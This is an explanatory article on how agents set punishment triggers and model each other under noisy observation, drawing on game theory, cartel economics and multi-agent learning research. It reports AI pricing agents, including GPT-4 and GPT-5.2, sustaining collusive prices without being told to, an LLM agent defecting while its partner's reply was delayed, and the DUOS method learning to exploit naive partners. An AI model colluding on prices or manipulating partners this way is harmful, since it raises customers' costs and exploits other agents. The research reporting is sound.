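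One common method, social value orientation, penalises an agent when its reward differs from the average of the others. With this method, high-reward and low-reward agents zapped equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues conclude that the low-reward agents were targeting them because this narrowed the gap in rewards. An agent could therefore be zapped for earning more, even if it was not overharvesting. Another method, inequity aversion, penalised the low-reward agents so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving.

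The solution is to compare each agent's reward with what that agent could have earned. Suppose two prisoners face a prisoner's dilemma, and one will serve five extra years whatever happens because of an earlier conviction. If both cooperate, they serve 1 year and 6 years, which looks very unequal, but each is two-thirds of the way from its worst available outcome to its best. When rewards were rescaled this way and agents learned about each other's rewards only from those nearby, social value orientation no longer led low-reward agents to target the others, and collective results improved.

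The rescaling uses the lowest and highest rewards that an agent has received so far in the game. This is a weakness because an agent that others have exploited from the start has never received a good reward. It may appear to be doing well because its rewards are compared with a highest reward that is itself poor.

### What language models treat as fair

LLM agents have no stated fairness principle, but they show habits in how they divide resources. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of models negotiated over resources that they needed for different projects. Both models requested the same amount of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds (from 10.7% for GPT-5 Mini to 15.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5), and in almost half of those rounds another division would have served them better. The models defaulted to equal division when they could have asked what the other side needed.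 An agent with this habit could easily mistake a need-based request for greed, although the experiment did not include punishment and so could not test this.

Where the situation suggests an obvious division, some models find it without talking. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), models divided disks on a board, and both players lost 20% of a disk's value whenever they disagreed about who should get it. One model, GPT-oss-120B, performed about as well as a simple strategy that assigns each disk to the nearer player, which leaves little to dispute because both players can reach the same answer from the distances.

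Habits can also change abruptly. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) gradually increased the difference between how much two agents valued the same good. While the difference was small, the agents behaved symmetrically, and the second held back from the move that was best for it in the short run. Once the difference was large enough, both suddenly switched to selfish play. A partner that had learned what to expect before the switch would see the new behaviour as defection, and would be right if each agent's interest is defined selfishly.

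## Setting the trigger when observations are unreliable

Two agents can agree on what counts as defection and still be wrong about whether it happened. Backup agent A, for example, sees only whether a receipt arrives. An agent's trigger is the observed condition that makes it start punishing. CCC's reward threshold and APC's probability cut-off are triggers.

Noise causes two kinds of mistakes. In an execution error, an agent fails to do what it intended, as when B tries to store the file and its disk fails. In a perception error, an agent misreads what the other did, as with the lost receipt. A trigger's detection rate, d, is the share of defections that set it off, and its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of cooperative acts that set it off.

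### How many punishments hit cooperators

Suppose that 2% of all acts are defections, and that a detector has a d of 95% and an f of 5%. Out of 10,000 acts:

| | Acts | Punished |
|---|---|---|
| Defections | 200 | 190 |
| Cooperative acts | 9,800 | 490 |

Of the 680 punishments, 490 (72%) went to agents that had cooperated. The detector classifies 95% of acts of either kind correctly, but cooperative acts are 49 times as common as defections, so a 5% error rate produces more false alarms than there are defections.

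Successful deterrence raises the share of punishments that are wrongful. If the threat of punishment cuts defections to 0.2% of acts, the same detector flags 19 defections and 499 cooperative acts for punishment, so 96% of punishments are wrongful. At the original defection rate of 2%, the false-positive rate f would have to fall below 1.9% for most punishments to reach defectors, and to about 0.2% for nine in ten to do so.

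A second check can reduce the share of punishments that are wrongful if its errors are independent of the first check's. Suppose A responds to a missing receipt by asking B to send back a random piece of the file, and this test has the same error rates. If A punishes only when both checks fail, d drops to 90% and f to 0.25%, and the wrongful share falls from 72% to 12%. But a network fault that blocked the receipt may well block B's reply too, in which case the second check adds little.

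False alarms also accumulate. If the false-alarm rate f is 1% per round, the chance of at least one wrongful punishment in 100 rounds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If both agents watch each other, it is 87%. Under grim trigger, one such mistake permanently ends cooperation, while a more forgiving strategy limits the damage.

### What errors do to deterrence

Using a bigger fine to compensate for a poor detector has drawbacks, as the public goods game that Tang and colleagues used to analyse APC shows. Five players each decide whether to put 1 point into a common pool. The pool triples and the players split it equally, so each contributed point returns 0.6 to everyone, including the contributor. If all five contribute, each ends up 2 points better off than if nobody does. But each player loses 0.4 by contributing, whatever the others do.

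Now let each player fine every other player it believes to have held back. Call the fine F.

1. A player that holds back expects fines from four peers, each with probability d, for a total of 4Fd.
2. A player that contributes expects 4Ff, because each peer wrongly fines it with probability f.
3. Contributing therefore saves 4F(d − f) in fines and costs 0.4, so it pays only if 4F(d − f) > 0.4.

The fine has to exceed 0.1/(d − f). With a perfect detector this threshold is 0.1, the condition that Tang and colleagues derive. The threshold rises if the detector misses more defections or wrongly flags more cooperation.

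Contributors then also receive the larger fine. Suppose everyone contributes and, as in Tang and colleagues' experiments, the punisher loses as much as the target from each fine. Each contributor loses 4Ff from the fines it receives and another 4Ff from the fines it imposes, for a total of 0.8f/(d − f) when F is at its minimum. The table sets d at 0.9.

| False-alarm rate | Smallest deterrent fine | Cost of wrongful punishment to each contributor | What remains of the gain of 2 |
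|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.167 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.8 | −0.8 |

From the first row to the last, the fine quadruples, but losses from mistakes rise 28-fold because contributors are fined more often as well as more heavily. Once f passes about 0.64, the players would be better off with no punishment and no contributions. Harsher fines can restore deterrence when the detector is poor, but a better detector would do so with smaller losses.

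The cost can also be written as 0.8/(d/f − 1), so it depends only on the ratio of d to f. A detector with a d of 0.95 and an f of 0.05 has a ratio of 19, needs a fine of 0.11, and costs each contributor 0.044. Suppose that a stricter trigger catches only half of all defections but has an f of 0.01. Its ratio is 50, so it costs each contributor only 0.016, even though it needs a fine of 0.20, nearly twice as large. A harsher fine is therefore worthwhile when it lets the designer demand stronger evidence, but not when it makes up for weak evidence.

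In practice, learning agents need more than the minimum. Tang and colleagues tried punisher's costs up to 1.4 and got full cooperation at all of them when the fine was at least 0.3. With a fine of 0.2, they got it only when the cost was 0.4 or less. For their main experiments in this game, they set both the fine and the cost at 0.7. Those settings leave a comfortable margin when the detector is accurate, but with an f of 0.1 each contributor would lose 0.56 per round instead of 0.1. The calculation also assumes that wrongly fined players don't retaliate, and the losses are higher if they do.

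### Price wars that nobody provoked

Economists encountered this problem when studying cartels. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled firms that have tacitly agreed to limit output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not the others' output, and demand varies at random. A low price may mean that a firm has cheated by producing more, or only that demand fell.

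In their model, the firms hold back output as long as the price stays above a trigger level. If it falls below that level, they start a price war, in which they all produce more for a fixed number of periods, and then return to the agreement. The prospect of a price war makes cheating unprofitable, so no firm cheats. Every price war is therefore caused by a fall in demand, and the firms carry it out knowing that nobody cheated.

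The firms have to go through with such a war, even though it seems pointless. A prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, in which the agents can't see each other's moves, shows why. After each round, both agents see the same signal, which is either good or bad. It is bad with probability f = 0.1 if both cooperated and d = 0.8 if one defected. After a bad signal, both defect for T rounds and then start afresh.

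Let v be the value of being in a cooperative phase, over and above what permanent mutual defection would give. Each cooperative round adds 2 points, and a war delays the rest by T rounds, so

v = 2 + γ(1 − fx)v, where x = 1 − γᵀ.

Defecting gains 2 points at once and raises the chance of a war by d − f. A war costs xv. So defection doesn't pay as long as

2 ≤ γ(d − f)xv, which works out as x ≥ (1 − γ)/(γ(d − 2f)).

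At γ = 0.9, x has to be at least 0.185, and a war of two rounds is just long enough (x = 0.19). On average the agents cooperate for ten rounds and then fight for two, which gives each of them 2.67 per round.

If the agents notice that every war so far has been a mistake and agree to stop having them, a bad signal no longer has consequences. Defecting then earns 2 extra points in every round, and both agents end up with 1 point per round. With the wars, each agent averages 0.33 points less than under uninterrupted cooperation, but 1.67 more than under mutual defection. Excusing bad luck fails for the same reason unless somebody can check the excuse, because a cheat would also claim bad luck. If the agents can check it, for instance by consulting independent figures on demand, they have a better detector and should use it.

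In Green and Porter's equilibrium, every punishment is wrongful and the mechanism is working as intended, so a high wrongful share in the base rates above doesn't show that a trigger is badly set. An assessor also needs to know how much harm the mistakes do, what the threat protects, and whether a better signal is practical to obtain. The formula also implies that, with these payoffs, no war is long enough to deter defection if f is more than half of d, however patient the agents are.

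Later work on the model led to the same conclusion about strict triggers as the public goods arithmetic. Pearce, quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), explains that milder punishment over a wider range of prices is generally less efficient because the wider range separates good behaviour from bad less well. In the example, a trigger with a d of 0.5 and an f of 0.01 needs wars of three rounds instead of two, but they come once in 100 cooperative rounds instead of once in ten. The average payoff rises from 2.67 to 2.94.

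In Green and Porter's model, all the firms see the same price, so they all know that a price war has begun and when it will end. Many agents lack a shared signal like this. The backup agents keep separate logs, so B can't tell that A's refusal is a punishment. If both agents acted on a shared log, their situation would be closer to that of the firms, even if the log were sometimes wrong.

It is less clear whether real players behave like the model. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* tested the theory in an experiment with people and found that good monitoring did make collusion easier, but that permanent price wars described the players' behaviour better than temporary ones. In a rival theory by Rotemberg and Saloner, firms can see the state of demand. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) notes that price wars in their model come in booms rather than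 slumps. This is because undercutting wins the most customers when demand is high. Similarly, any fixed fine may deter defection on an ordinary day but fail on the day when defecting is worth most.

### Pricing algorithms that learn under noise

Pricing programs are the best-studied case of agents learning to cooperate when they can't fully observe each other. Their cooperation raises prices for customers, so the public benefits when it breaks down.

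Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, began with sellers that could see each other's past prices perfectly. The sellers were programs using Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table estimating the long-run profit from each price in each situation, and updates an entry every time it tries that price in that situation. Two programs chose among 15 prices, and the situation was the pair of prices from the previous period. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92. Nobody told the programs to collude, and they could not communicate. After training, they earned about 85% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. When the researchers forced one program to undercut for a single period, the other cut its price too, and then both returned to the old level, which looks like punishment followed by forgiveness.

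Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, then put the same kind of program into a market adapted from Green and Porter. Two sellers each choose how much to produce, from 70 to 105 units. The price is 290 minus their total output when demand is low and 310 minus their total output when demand is high, with equal probability. Each program sees only the last price, and about a third of the possible prices are ambiguous. For example, a price of 140 can mean that both sellers produced 75 units when demand was low, or that one produced 75 and the other 95 when demand was high.

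The researchers ran 1,000 sessions and measured the share of the possible collusive profit that the programs obtained:

| | Steady demand | Demand varies slightly | Demand varies a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the rival's output | 84.2% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Sees only the price | 89.6% | 76.3% | 71.9% |

With steady demand, the price reveals the rival's output, so the lower-left figure is a baseline for the simpler program, which has fewer situations to learn. Excluding the effect of variable demand itself, the loss from ambiguous prices is about 9 percentage points when demand varies slightly and about 18 when it varies a lot. Regulators have considered hiding each seller's prices or output from the others to prevent algorithmic collusion, which on these figures would help, but not very much.

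Unlike Green and Porter's firms, the programs couldn't count how long a price war had lasted, because they remembered only one period. If a program punished every low price with the same high output, the price would stay low and the war would never end. On average, the programs instead learned to respond to a fall in price with an increase in output small enough for the price to recover somewhat. The next response was then weaker, and the war faded out over several periods. The programs did this after both forced deviations and ordinary falls in demand, so they also punished rivals that had done nothing wrong.

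When demand varied a lot, the average response also changed shape. Output stayed almost the same across higher prices, where a fall could easily be bad luck, and rose only when the price was very low. This is roughly the strict trigger that the theory recommends. However, Calzolari and colleagues found this pattern by averaging over all 1,000 sessions, and individual pairs varied a great deal, so it may not describe what any one pair learned.

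### Whether the algorithms really punish

A fall in price followed by a recovery may have nothing to do with deterrence. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the 2020 market, where sellers see each other's prices. They reproduced the original result. After a forced price cut, the rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and prices recovered in about five periods. They then stopped the programs from learning and tested whether the rival's response served as a deterrent.

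When a program was forced to raise its price to the monopoly level, its rival also cut its own price, from about 1.78 to 1.51, in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. Raising the price is a cooperative move in this game, so the programs "punished" cooperation in much the same way as defection. This alone doesn't settle whether the price cuts were really punishment, because a trigger strategy may legitimately react to any departure from the agreed price.

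The recovery was also uninformative. A frozen pair always responds to the same two prices in the same way, so its behaviour must eventually repeat. In 914 of the pairs, every possible starting point led to the same repeating pattern, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. Even pairs of programs filled with random numbers returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time, although they took 14 steps on average, compared with 5 for trained pairs.

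Profits are the most direct measure of whether defection pays. A one-period price cut lost money in 92% of the pairs. On average, it gained 0.035 at first and lost 0.208 afterwards. Calvano and colleagues had tested the same deviation, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the best possible plan against each frozen rival. This plan, which can involve deviating repeatedly, raised profits by 17.5% on average. The programs never found these plans because they had stopped experimenting. When the researchers matched 2,048 trained programs with a rival that actually played grim trigger and began by cooperating, 77% of them undercut it within four periods and set off its permanent punishment.

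So the high prices are real, but the threat that was supposed to sustain them is mostly absent. The audit covers only one simple kind of program in one market, and not the market with ambiguous prices. In five pairs trained until their behaviour had settled, as in the original study, the gain from the best plan was also smaller, at 10.4%. Still, the result weakens the evidence from the market with ambiguous prices, because Calzolari and colleagues identified price wars there mainly by forcing a deviation and watching the recovery. Their programs may have learned something like Green and Porter's strategy, or they may return to the same behaviour after any shock.

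The second reading is possible in theory, since *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning sellers can sustain high prices by "naive collusion", without punishment. The practical importance of these programs is also uncertain. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that there is little evidence of firms using Q-learning to set prices, and cites work in which the collusion disappears when the programs keep experimenting enough.

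The audit gives designers of punishment mechanisms a useful test. Before concluding that an agent punishes defection, designers can force its partner to make an unusually generous move. If the agent responds as it does to defection, it can't tell the two apart and may punish a partner for trying to restore cooperation.

### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices without a long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) placed pairs of GPT-4 agents in a similar market in runs of 300 periods. Each agent received both sellers' prices and its own sales for the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation.

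The researchers compared two sets of instructions over 21 runs each. The first repeated that profit was the priority, while the second noted that undercutting the competitor usually sells more. Prices rose above the competitive level under both, but the first set led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits.

To look for punishment, Fish and colleagues estimated how an agent's price depends on its competitor's price in the previous period. A 1-point cut by the competitor was associated with a cut of 0.10 in the next period under the profit-focused instructions, and 0.02 under the other instructions. The response faded gradually, and more slowly under the profit-focused instructions. Fish and colleagues call this consistent with a reward-punishment scheme. That is fair, but a seller has little reason not to undercut a rival that responds to each dollar of undercutting by lowering its own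 price only 10 cents. The audit of Q-learning is another reason not to treat a positive correlation as proof of deterrence.

Their evidence that the agents expect punishment is stronger, because it comes from an intervention. They returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set prices 0.039 higher on average, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by nearly the same amount. This suggests that an LLM agent may avoid undercutting because it learned about price wars in training, whether or not its competitor would ever start one. If so, a designer can get some deterrence with very few punishments, and therefore few wrongful ones. However, the agents rarely mentioned price wars unprompted. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their notes contained "price war" or "pricing war".

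Since less patient agents should be harder to deter, Fish and colleagues also told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones. The average price hardly changed (1.685 against 1.689), and the agents wrote about price wars more often. Instructions evidently don't reliably set an LLM agent's γ.

In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the profit-focused instructions. The average price was 1.79, well above the competitive 1.47, so the tendency had persisted through two years of model development. In an earlier check, they added random changes in demand and got similar results. But the agents could see each other's prices, so the noise didn't hide who had undercut whom. This check therefore didn't test wrongful punishment, and the LLM experiments leave open how such agents would behave in Green and Porter's market.

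### When the evidence arrives late

Delayed observations weaken deterrence even when they are accurate. If an agent playing grim trigger learns of a defection L rounds later than it normally would, the defector gets 5 points per round for L + 1 rounds before its payoff drops to 1. The threat of punishment then deters defection only if γ raised to the power L + 1 is at least 1/2. The minimum γ is the familiar 0.5 with no delay, 0.71 with a delay of one round, and 0.93 with a delay of nine rounds.

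It is sometimes worth waiting before punishing. Suppose that 5% of the receipts for stored files are missing at midnight, but four out of five of those turn up within a day. If A waits a day before acting, its false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 1%, and its chance of wrongly punishing B at least once in 100 nights from over 99% to 63%. Waiting raises the threshold to 0.71, but agents that expect to work together for months should easily meet it. Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026), in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, cite a proof by Fudenberg and colleagues that players who wait long enough before responding can sustain cooperation even when observations lag.

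Nishimoto and colleagues tested what LLM agents do when the delay is imposed on them. Two copies of GPT-5-mini, or two of Claude Sonnet 4, played a continuous 60-second prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, and could switch between cooperating and defecting every second. Each switch took effect and became known to the partner after a delay of 0 to 20 seconds. The agents knew about the delay, and their only goal was to maximise their own reward.

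Cooperation followed a U-shape, as it was most common with no delay, fell sharply at 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20. Nishimoto and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects. A delay postpones retaliation, which makes defecting more attractive. One agent, whose partner hadn't yet responded to its defection, concluded that the silence "indicates patience and willingness to maintain mutual cooperation", and went on to defect. But a longer delay also slows the cycle of retaliation, so fewer rounds of it fit into the game. A simple simulation produced the same U-shape with agents that mostly play tit-for-tat and otherwise defect more often as the delay grows.

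The fall in cooperation at moderate delays is plausible and fits earlier experiments with people. The recovery at longer delays is less convincing as a general result. Nishimoto and colleagues measured cooperation over the last 20 seconds of each game. With a 20-second delay, a defection at the start of the game takes effect at second 20 and the earliest reply at second 40, just as the measurement begins, which leaves little time for a retaliation cycle to form. The agents could also see only the last 15 seconds of history, so by the time the reply arrived, they could no longer see the defection that provoked it.

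The sample was also small, with ten games for each delay, and the researchers gave every agent the same highly agreeable, careless and anxious personality. They observed that the agreeable agents often went back to cooperating soon after a defection, which other agents might not do. Longer games with a longer history would show whether cooperation really recovers at long delays or whether 60 seconds is too short for the conflict to develop.

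## Working out what the other agent intends

A trigger determines when an agent starts punishing, but its next steps should depend on why the other agent defected, or whether it defected at all. Backup agent B may have refused to store a file to benefit itself, because its disk failed, or in response to something A did. To choose between these explanations, A needs an opponent model, an estimate of B's policy, aims or way of learning. An error in this model can do more damage than a single false alarm because A also uses the model to interpret B's later actions.

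### A belief that feeds itself

The agents take turns, which keeps the steps separate. B handles A's files on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and A handles B's on Tuesday and Thursday. A assumes that B is either a cooperator, which defects 5% of the time, or a defector, which defects 95% of the time. A starts with a 10% probability that B is a defector.

1. On Monday B stores A's file, but the receipt goes missing and A records a refusal. A refusal is 19 times as likely from a defector as from a cooperator (95/5), so A multiplies its odds by 19. They go from 1:9 to 19:9, which is a probability of 68%.
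2. On Tuesday A punishes B by refusing its file. B plays tit-for-tat, so on Wednesday it refuses A's. A multiplies its odds by 19 again and reaches 98%.
3. On Thursday A refuses, on Friday B refuses, and A reaches 99.9%.

A's arithmetic was correct, and B never refused a file unprovoked. Under A's model, three stored files would bring the probability back to 10%. But B won't store any while A keeps punishing it, so A never gets the evidence that could correct its belief.

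A's mistake is to assume that B refuses at the same rate whatever A does. Suppose A replaces the cooperator in its model with a reciprocator, which refuses 5% of the time after A has stored its file and 90% of the time after A has refused to. A defector refuses 95% of the time in either case. Wednesday's refusal is now only 1.06 times as likely from a defector as from a reciprocator (95/90), so it is almost no evidence of which one B is.

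| A's probability that B is a defector | Fixed types | B reacts to A |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 10% |
| After Monday's missing receipt | 68% | 68% |
| After Wednesday's refusal | 98% | 69% |
| After Friday's refusal | 99.9% | 70% |

The general error is to mistake another agent's response to one's own behavior for a fixed trait of that agent. Psychologists call a similar habit in people the fundamental attribution error.

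A still suspects B under the better model, but A would learn far more by cooperating once than by punishing repeatedly. If A stores B's file on Thursday, a reciprocator will probably store A's on Friday and a defector will probably refuse. A's probability that B is a defector would fall from 69% to about 11% if B stores the file, and rise to 98% if B refuses.

Whether this test is worthwhile also depends on which model A uses. Suppose the host loses 1 point by storing a file and the owner gains 2, so that each completed exchange leaves both agents 1 point better off. A loses 1 point by running the test if B is a defector, and gains 1 point in every remaining exchange if B is a reciprocator. Ignoring errors and discounting, the test is worthwhile when the number of remaining exchanges is greater than A's odds that B is a defector. After Friday, those odds are about 2.4 to 1 under the better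 model, so three more exchanges are enough. Under the model with fixed types, they are 762 to 1. At one exchange every two days, A would then need to expect more than four years of further dealings, so the wrong model also removes A's reason to run the test that would show the model is wrong.

### When leniency is the mistake

The political scientist Robert Jervis described this error between states in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. In his spiral model, both sides mainly want to be safe. When one arms to protect itself, the other sees a threat and arms too. The first knows its own intentions were peaceful, so it concludes that only an aggressor would have reacted that way. Historians often cite the approach to the First World War as an example. The remedy in this model is to reassure the other side.

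Jervis contrasted this model with the deterrence model, in which the other side really does want to expand and takes concessions as a sign of weakness. Reassurance is then a mistake, and the standard example is the appeasement of Germany in the 1930s. The two models recommend opposite policies, and which is right depends on what the other side wants.

In both of Jervis's models, each side reacts to the other's actions. A reciprocator fits the spiral model. An opportunist, which refuses to store files as long as A tolerates it but stores them once A punishes refusal, fits the deterrence model. The unconditional defector in A's original model fits neither, because nothing A does will change its behaviour. The table gives A's long-run gain per exchange from two policies.

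| B's type | A answers each refusal with a refusal | A always stores |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator, already in a retaliation cycle | 0 | 1 |
| Opportunist | 1 | −1 |
| Unconditional defector | 0 | −1 |

If A and B have both been refusing to cooperate, B could be any of the three types. A can distinguish a reciprocator from the other two by cooperating once, as long as A is ready to stop if B takes advantage. The amTFT agent runs this kind of test whenever it returns to cooperation after a punishment. A patient opportunist could pass the test once and exploit A later, so it is better for A to start with low stakes and raise them gradually.

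### Agents that allow for each other's learning

A can model a tit-for-tat partner by including its own last move in the prediction, because the partner's rule never changes. A learning partner is harder to model because punishment changes its rule. The usual shortcut in reinforcement learning is to treat other agents as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán points out that this is correct only when those agents are not learning.

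Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a learning rule, LOLA, that takes the partner's learning into account. They compared it with a naive learner, which changes its policy in whatever direction would increase its own reward if the partner stayed the same. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the numbers that determine the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ for their expected total rewards. A naive learner tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the step that the partner would take next if it were a naive learner. This leads to the update

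change in θ₁ = δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂,

where δ and η are step sizes, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are the rates of change with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. The first term is the naive update. In the second, ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 would gain from a change in its partner's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1 can alter the direction in which the partner learns. Together they move agent 1 towards policies that teach the partner to do what benefits agent 1. Research on methods like this goes by the name of opponent shaping.

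Taking account of the other agent's learning can produce reciprocity without anyone programming it. In Foerster and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other agent 2. Suppose A's probability of cooperating is higher by r after B has cooperated than after B has defected. If B cooperates one more time, it loses 1 point now and gains an expected 2γr points in the next round, where γ is the discount factor. B therefore gains overall if r > 1/(2γ), which is 0.52 for the γ of 0.96 used in the experiments. Above that threshold, B learns to cooperate, which gives A 2 points a round. A naive learner ignores this effect on B's learning, but a LOLA agent takes it into account and so has a reason to make its cooperation depend on B's.

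In the experiments, two LOLA agents with exact knowledge of the game averaged −1.06 points per round, close to the −1 for full cooperation. Two naive learners averaged −1.98, which is almost complete defection. Foerster and colleagues also report that the agents played tit-for-tat 81.0% of the time with LOLA and 20.8% with naive learning. The 20.8% figure is hard to reconcile with such a low reward, so the rewards are the safer evidence.

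Most of these results depended on information that a real agent wouldn't have. A LOLA agent needs its partner's policy parameters and payoffs to calculate its update. In a version of the game Coins, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they had access to each other's parameters. This fell to about 60% when they had to estimate the parameters from observed moves, not far above the 50% expected from agents that ignore colour.

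### When both expect the other to yield

A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is naive, so two LOLA agents are wrong about each other. This does no harm in the prisoner's dilemma, since each becomes more reciprocal to teach the other. Foerster and colleagues also paired an ordinary LOLA agent with a second-order one, which correctly assumed that its partner used LOLA. Both agents did slightly worse with this more accurate model. The second-order agent earned −1.17 and its partner −1.14, while two ordinary LOLA agents in the same set of experiments earned −1.04 each.

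In other games, the shared mistake leaves the agents worse off. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other but doesn't allow for being shaped itself. One of the paper's examples, the tandem game, could describe two backup agents that share a network link. Each agent's payoff is twice the bandwidth it takes minus the square of the total that both take. Their combined payoff is highest when the total is 0.5, but two naive learners settle at a total of 1.

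A LOLA agent calculates that if it takes more, congestion will make its partner cut back. If it assumes that the partner learns with a step size of 0.1, it expects the partner to give up 0.2 units for every extra unit the agent takes. Both agents reason this way and take more than they otherwise would, and each then finds that the other has not cut back. In Jervis's terms, each applies the deterrence model to the other.

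Researchers have proposed two main corrections:

- *Stable Opponent Shaping*, or SOS, reduces the shaping when it threatens to prevent the agents from settling. *LOQA* (2024) describes it as a mixture of LOLA and a more stable method called look-ahead, which anticipates the partner's next step without trying to influence it. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) reports that SOS avoids LOLA's overshoot in the tandem game and still mostly learns tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma.
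- COLA, by Willi and colleagues, removes the false assumption. It trains neural networks to produce a pair of updates, each of which is the right shaping step given the update that the other agent will actually make.

The following results, calculated with a step size of 0.1 and equal shares, show where each method settles in the tandem game. The last row uses one of several solutions to COLA's equations.

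| | Total bandwidth taken | Payoff to each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Best joint outcome | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Two naive learners, or two SOS agents | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Two LOLA agents | 1.31 | −0.41 |
| Two agents with consistent updates | 1.17 | −0.20 |

Accurate predictions halve the damage in this example, but the agents still end up worse off than two naive learners. Willi and colleagues prove more generally that consistent updates do not necessarily preserve a game's stable outcomes. This contradicted earlier researchers' suspicion that the false assumption caused the arrogance. An agent that predicts its partner's reaction perfectly may still use the prediction to push for more.

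In other tests, COLA converged at step sizes where LOLA did not, and it was the only method tested that consistently reached the fair split in a bargaining game at a high step size. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each prefers the other to swerve. COLA and exact LOLA swerved, but the commonly used approximation of LOLA crashed, as did SOS, the correction that works best in the tandem game. But COLA requires full access to both agents' payoffs and parameters, which limits its use between agents from different companies.

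### Shaping without access to the other agent

More recent methods need less information. Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues introduced in 2025, works in larger environments and with more than two agents. It changes the advantage that an agent learns from, which is a measure of how much better an action is than the average action in the same situation. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula. For two agents, it amounts to

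adjusted advantage = own advantage + βγ × (discounted sum of own past advantages) × (the other's advantage),

where β sets the strength of the shaping. Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and an action would give each agent an advantage of 1. If the previous round brought the agent an advantage of 2, the adjusted figure is 2.62, and training encourages the action. If the previous round brought −2, the figure is −0.62, and training discourages the action even though it benefits both agents. This is reciprocity in a single formula. But the sum of past advantages doesn't record who was responsible for a bad round, so an agent could learn to punish its partner for the consequences of its own mistake.

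*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies the same approach to beliefs. An agent can steer anything its partner updates predictably, and LOLA is the special case in which it steers the partner's policy parameters. In the backup example, A's suspicion rises from 68% to 98% if B refuses A's file on Wednesday, and falls back to 10% if B stores it. If B knew how A updates, it would therefore store the file rather than retaliate for Tuesday's punishment, and the cycle would end on Wednesday even though A's model is still wrong.

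An agent can also use shaping to exploit its opponent. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a method called DUOS that learns its own learning rule. Once trained, DUOS uses only its own payoffs and the moves it observes. Over 50 matches of the prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner facing DUOS went from cooperating in about half of the rounds to cooperating in 92.9%, while DUOS ended up cooperating in only 16.4%. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, these rates give the naive learner about 0.6 points per round, less than the 1 point it could have secured by always defecting.

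To check that shaping was responsible, Lee and colleagues repeated the games with DUOS's policy frozen after the first match. The naive learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so its cooperation had depended on how DUOS kept changing its behaviour. Even an accurate snapshot of DUOS's policy at any one moment would therefore have missed the exploitation.

Two copies of DUOS, however, cooperated with each other in 99.8% of the final rounds, probably because 40% of the training games were against copies and 40% against naive learners. Two earlier shapers, M-FOS and SHAPER, trained only against naive learners. In Chicken, both drove straight ahead. DUOS, which had trained on the prisoner's dilemma but not on Chicken, refused to yield to them, so they mostly crashed. M-FOS and SHAPER also had the two lowest scores in Chicken against copies of themselves. Lee and colleagues suggest that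 training against naive learners had taught M-FOS and SHAPER mainly to exploit. If so, the choice of training partners can reintroduce LOLA's false assumption even when it isn't written into the learning rule.

DUOS had the highest average score of the methods that played all five games (0.815, against 0.713 for SHAPER, where 1 is the best score in each game). But the researchers who developed DUOS also ran the tournament, and in Coins its rule was ordinary reinforcement learning with no shaping. They also left out Advantage Alignment and LOQA's method because neither passed their reproduction tests, so the tournament doesn't rank DUOS against two of its main competitors.

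### How language models read their opponents

LLM agents usually model their opponents from the move history in their prompt. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments against classic strategies and each other, and required them to explain every move. In a sample of about 3,200 explanations, roughly three-quarters of those from OpenAI's and Google's models referred to the opponent's likely behaviour. That figure includes some very simple reasoning, because one of the two language models that coded the explanations counted any remark such as "they cooperated, so I will too" as opponent modelling.

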